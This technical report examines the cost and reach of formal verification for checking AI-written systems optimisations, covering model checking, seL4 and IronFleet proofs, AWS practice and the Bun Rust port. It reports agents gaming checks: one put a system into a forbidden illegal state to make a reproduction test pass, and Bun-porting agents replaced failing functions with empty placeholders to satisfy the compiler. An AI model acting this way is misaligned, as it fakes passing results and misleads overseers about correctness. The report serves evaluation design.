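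Using a different LLM for the check may help, but there is little evidence on how much. Yang and colleagues compared LLMs' scores when they wrote the proofs for their own specifications with their scores when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the proofs. The stronger LLMs didn't score higher by verifying their own work. But Rocq checks every proof, so an LLM couldn't have passed its own work too easily, and the comparison doesn't test whether two LLMs share the same misunderstanding. SysMoBench uses an LLM to match the names in a model to those in the logs and invariants. The researchers inspected the matches and tested ten altered versions of models known to be correct, all of which got perfect scores.

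Evidence from outside the AI is more convincing. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a test in which a tool based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 received recordings of a small Etcd program but no properties to check. The tool wrote a model and an invariant, and the resulting counterexample matched an open bug report. The report was filed after the LLM's training data ended, so the LLM can't have remembered it. This single success doesn't show how often such invariants are wrong or useless.

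Specula applies a similar test to every violation by having the agent reproduce the counterexample in the real code, but the agent can cheat here too. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. The agent correctly gave up on 33, but for the other six it put the running system into an illegal state to make the test succeed, which its instructions forbade. With Opus 4.8, the researchers saw no such cases. An evaluator can prevent this kind of cheating by running the test in an environment where the agent can send requests and trigger crashes but can't edit the system's memory.

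Reproduction exposes only false counterexamples. If the model lacks the run that leads to a fault, TLC reports no counterexample to reproduce. One way to look for false passes is to put known faults into the code, have the AI write a model of it as usual, and see whether TLC finds them. Qian Cheng and colleagues report that AI-written models reproduced known bugs in five systems. For the leader election, the evaluator could occasionally check the version that forgets its vote as if it were another candidate. If that version passes, the evaluator's other passes are suspect too.

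## The cost and reach of formal methods on large systems

An accurate model is of little use to a search if checking it takes too long. The leader election was easy to check because it had three servers, one term and one possible crash. On a larger system, a model checker needs more computing time, and a proof takes more work to write and keep up to date.

### How the number of states grows

Suppose each server in a model can be in any of 50 states. Three servers then have up to 50³, or 125,000, combinations, and seven have up to 50⁷, about 780 billion. A model checker that examines a million combinations a second would need nine days for seven servers and about 62 years for nine. Engineers call this growth "state explosion".

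A system may never reach some of these combinations, so the true number can be much smaller. In the leader election, the faulty design could reach only 52 of its 150 combinations. But the calculation leaves out the network. Seven servers have 42 one-way connections, and if each can carry one message or none, the number of states can grow by a factor of up to 2⁴², which is more than four trillion.

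Engineers can shrink a model with bounds, symmetry and abstraction. A bound limits the number of servers, crashes or requests, so the check misses any fault that needs more of them. Bounded checks are still useful because many faults appear in small models.

Symmetry reduction treats servers as interchangeable. If the checker has examined the case where A leads and B and C follow, it can skip the case where B leads and A and C follow. Counting only how many servers are in each state reduces the 780 billion combinations to 232 million. This is safe only if the design treats all servers alike. If ties go to the server with the lowest number, for example, merging these cases can hide a fault. TLC's symmetry reduction can also miss violations of liveness properties.

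Abstraction merges states that differ only in details considered irrelevant to the property. If one of those details does matter, such as whether a vote has reached the disk, faulty code can pass the check against the model.

| Model | Seven servers | Nine servers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 states per server | 9 days | 62 years |
| 50 states per server, with symmetry | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10 states per server, after abstraction | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
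| 10 states per server, with symmetry | Under a second | Under a second |

These savings make many protocol models practical, but someone has to justify each one. A search can also invalidate a saving, for example by adding a rule that favours one server.

### What a proof costs

A proof can cover all the states at once, usually by relying on an invariant, which is a property that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed step. In the leader election, the invariant is roughly that a leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes twice in a term. However many servers there are, any two majorities share at least one, so a second leader in the same term would need that server to have voted twice.

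The work on the seL4 microkernel showed that finding the invariants is the hard part. The kernel's main proof establishes that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code.

Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to build and 20.5 to prove correct. About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The total came to $362 per line of code, and they estimated $127 per line for a second kernel built the same way. The longest stage of the proof linked the abstract specification to a detailed design, and 80% of the effort in that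 stage went into invariants.

Early use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification exposed another 144 that testing had missed. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the design, but some could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Distributed systems have since come to need less work to verify. IronFleet is a method for proving both their safety and liveness properties. *IronFleet* (2015), a review of the work, reports that developing the method and two working systems took 3.7 person-years. One of the systems is a library of about 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# that uses the Paxos protocol to keep copies of a program synchronised across several servers. Part of the reduction in work probably comes from Dafny, which uses an automatic solver to fill in many steps of a proof.

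### The cost of changing verified code

A search changes code constantly, so the effort of repairing proofs matters more than the effort of writing the first one. On seL4, a local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call also took a day to write, and about a week at most to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

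The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much verification work a change needs. One seL4 change added a permission that a program can use once, to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel depended on. A short ADRS candidate can also break such invariants.

Verification also affected speed. The seL4 developers wrote a fast path for messages between programs, which took 224 processor cycles before verification. The proof exposed errors in a few unusual cases, and the extra checks needed to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Further optimisation brought the verified version down to 227, but the best unverified version takes 188. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but they hold back because the fast path keeps changing and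 each small gain needs more proof work. A team using ADRS would produce such gains much faster and could soon have many of them waiting for proofs.

Teams with frequent releases have chosen lighter methods for this reason. CCF, the Microsoft system whose engineers checked recorded runs against a TLA+ specification, has a minor release or patch every 11 days on average. *Smart Casual Verification of CCF's Distributed Consensus and Consistency Protocols* (2024) concludes that the system's verification has to be continuous, automatic and light enough to run with the ordinary tests.

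### What a proof leaves to trust

Every proof depends on parts that it doesn't cover. These include the specification, the verification tools, the operating system and the code that connects the verified program to the disk and network. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

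| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to its surroundings | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash could lose data |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make IronFleet's verifier accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |

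The researchers found no bugs in the protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs appear to have worked well on the parts they covered. The researchers examined three research prototypes, which is too few to estimate how often verified software fails.

An automated search would be most likely to exploit the gap in IronFleet's specification. Networks can deliver a message twice, so the server recognises repeated requests and ignores them. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover repeated requests and that their definition of correctness didn't include them. A search that rewards speed could favour the same change, because remembering old requests takes time and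 memory. The resulting program could then credit the same deposit twice and still have a valid proof.

Another bug was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing what the server had missed. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use. A bounded model with a few requests would not have exposed this bug either.

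seL4's proof has a similar gap, because none of its models include time. It therefore can't rule out that one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

Ordinary testing can find most of these faults. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for the interfaces of verified systems, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An ADRS evaluator could run such tests alongside the proof check and prevent the LLM from editing the connecting code.

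More recent faults in Raft implementations come from a related gap. Raft's formal TLA+ specification covers only the core protocol, and programmers still have to turn it into code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that this code is only as reliable as the assumptions its programmers make, whether they are people or LLMs. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest the same.

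### Questions that no checker can always answer

Some checks can't be fully automated, however fast the computer. Suppose an LLM rewrites a database query to make it faster, and the evaluator has to check whether the new query always returns the same rows as the old one. The evaluator could test both queries on every small database, then on larger ones. It would eventually find a difference if there were one, but it would run forever if the queries were equivalent.

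No method can decide whether two queries are equivalent in every case. For any program, it is possible to write a query that returns a row if a table holds the complete record of the program's run, from its first step to the step at which it stops, and nothing otherwise. If the program runs forever, no table can hold such a record, so the query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing. A checker that could settle every case could therefore tell whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

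This result rules out a checker that can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, but a tool may still decide it for a particular pair. It can always do so for simple queries that only join tables, select rows with matching values and choose columns. For other queries, the evaluator can reject rewrites the tool can't decide, as with any other undecided candidate, but it will lose some faster queries.

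Engineers can check a change that spans several components, but they can't save work by checking each component separately, as they commonly do. Two components with 1,000 states each have 2,000 states to check separately, but up to a million to check together. When engineers check components separately, they write a contract for each one, such as "the storage layer never loses a confirmed write", and check the other component on the assumption that this contract holds.

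An optimisation inside the storage layer requires checking only that layer. A candidate that confirms writes before they reach the disk changes the layer's contract, so engineers have to check every component that relied on it. The seL4 reply permission took a lot of work for much the same reason. The code in the ADRS experiments was usually short and self-contained, but Cheng and colleagues expect later searches to change several components at once. Checking each candidate would then take much more work.

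### How Amazon divides the work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one of the best-documented large users of formal methods. Its engineers have used TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). Many of them found it hard to learn, so AWS also adopted P, a language in which a design is a set of state machines that send each other messages. AWS has developed P further since 2019. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), describe where the company uses each method:

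| Part of AWS | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the S3 storage service | Model checking in P | Removed several design bugs early, during a change that made reads always return the latest data |
| Commit protocol of the Aurora database | Models in P and TLA+ | Cut a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 |
| Running distributed systems | Comparing their logs with a P specification | Connects the checked design with the code |
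| ShardStore, a part of S3 | Random tests against a specification, with injected failures | Tested correctness and sped up development |
| Cedar, a language for access rules | Proof in Dafny | Proved several security properties |
| Firecracker, which runs virtual machines | Proofs about its Rust code | Proved key properties of the boundary between a virtual machine and its host |
| RSA encryption on an Amazon processor | Proof in HOL Light | Confirmed optimisations that raise throughput by up to 94% |

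AWS uses proofs for small components that run constantly or where a mistake would be a serious security problem. It uses model checking for protocol designs, and much of the remaining work is testing, often against a formal specification that gives the expected answers. Even in Cedar, the proof covers a version written in Dafny, and engineers test the production Rust version by comparing its answers with the Dafny version's.

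The Aurora and RSA results come closest to what Charapko proposed. In both cases, engineers used a formal check to find out whether a faster design was still correct. Brooker and Desai say that such checks make cautious engineers bolder, because they can try aggressive optimisations without adding risk. An LLM could propose the optimisations instead, and the check would work in the same way.

The evidence has limits. Both men work at AWS, and Desai is one of P's creators. They don't report what the work cost, how many bugs each method found, or whether services with formal models fail less often. They say the tools are hard to learn and that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning.

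For overload, AWS relies more on simulation. Brooker and Desai argue that metastable failures don't fit neatly into safety or liveness properties, and describe modelling a system's stability as expensive and complex. One of their approaches adds probabilities to an existing model checker, so the same model can also estimate how long requests take. This would suit an ADRS evaluator, which has to judge both correctness and speed.

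A service can fail badly even when its engineers use formal methods. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* describes a 15-hour outage in AWS's largest region in October 2025. It began in the part of the DynamoDB database that manages network addresses. DynamoDB's engineers use P, but it isn't clear whether anyone had modelled the part that failed, so the outage is weak evidence about how well model checking works. Still, users depend on the whole service, and AWS has formally checked only parts of it.

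### Cheaper proofs and better specifications

AI could take over much of the work of writing proofs. Ye and colleagues' agents already write Lean proofs for faster versions of existing functions, but not for code that uses concurrency, files or networks, which are central to most of the systems Charapko had in mind. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* does cover distributed systems, but neither study shows that an agent could repair a 200,000-line proof after a change breaks its main invariants.

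Still, automating proofs could save much of the work of verifying a kernel like seL4. The proofs specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, while the two formal descriptions of what it should do took only seven person-months. If agents cut the proof work by 95%, writing the descriptions would become about half of the job.

A proof checker also limits the damage a careless agent can do. It tests every step, so an agent can't get a false statement accepted by arguing persuasively. This protection holds only if the agent can't change the statement or the checker.

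Keeping the statement fixed may be difficult in practice. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed design. About half fixed faults in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. The team discussed these changes with the kernel's designers. An agent that made hundreds of similar changes could weaken the specification without anyone noticing. A person would therefore have to approve each change, which would offset some of the saving in proof work.

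Making proofs easier to produce would also not fix a specification that lacks a requirement, such as IronFleet's. Brooker and Desai expect LLMs to help developers write specifications as well, but the evidence on AI-written specifications and models is much more mixed than the evidence on proofs.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from 535,496 lines of the language Zig, not counting comments, into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time, and cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so he isn't neutral. But Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code, a widely used programming tool, now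 runs on the Rust version.

Several checks decided whether the new code was acceptable:

- The Rust compiler ruled out memory errors in most of the code. About 4% is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give that guarantee.
- Bun's existing test suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. All the tests had to pass on six platforms.
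- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to find faults in it.
- Sumner monitored the process, read much of the code himself and made sure that the tests were really running.

Sumner describes no formal specification of what Bun should do and no proof that the two versions agree. The compiler came closest to a formal evaluator, but when the agents' task was to make the code compile, they got past it by replacing some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. He stopped this by giving the reviewers a stricter rule about workarounds.

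Sumner's team has fixed all 19 known regressions in the new version. One reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Another came from placing code the program needed inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so that code ran only in test builds, which still behaved correctly.

Requiring a proof that the old and new versions always behave the same way would have exposed both faults. But identical behaviour would have been the wrong requirement, because the port was meant to remove memory errors. The new release fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig version still has. Somebody would have had to specify which differences were improvements.

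A second seL4 would cost an estimated $127 a line. At that rate, verifying Bun would cost about $68 million, roughly 400 times as much as the port. This is a rough comparison. The real cost could be much higher because Bun has no agreed specification and depends on large C++ libraries, but AI-written proofs could lower it.

Bun was also a favourable case, because a port can reuse the old program's tests. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the implementation language. If agents had added half a million lines of new features in 11 days, no existing tests would have covered them. Even with the port, evaluation took longer than writing the code. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of security review and added automatic tests that continuously feed generated input to Bun's parsers. By July, these tests had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

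### Checking every candidate

The December experiments ran 100 iterations in one to eight hours, for at most $15 to $30. On average, each iteration took between 36 seconds and five minutes and cost no more than 30 cents. The table extends these figures to a search with 300 candidates and compares them with figures for running formal checks on one candidate at a time.

| Work | One candidate | 300 candidates |
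|---|---|---|
| An ordinary search iteration | 36 seconds to 5 minutes | 3 to 24 hours |
| Model check of seven servers, with symmetry | 4 minutes | 19 hours |
| The same check without symmetry | 9 days | More than 7 years |
| A person verifying a small seL4 optimisation | 2 to 3 days | 600 to 900 working days |

The first model check would about double the time a slow search takes, which many teams could accept. Verifying every candidate by hand is not feasible. The seL4 figures imply a labour cost of about $630 a day, so verifying 300 small changes would cost between $380,000 and $570,000, compared with less than $100 for the search itself.

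Machine-written proofs could fall between these extremes. If an agent needed an hour and $5 to prove one candidate correct, proofs for 300 candidates would cost $1,500 and take 12.5 days one after another, or about 19 hours with 16 agents working in parallel. Parallel work has a drawback in an evolutionary search, because a candidate can't serve as a parent for the next round until its proof is finished. If quicker checks first narrowed the candidates to five, proving them all would take five hours and cost $25.
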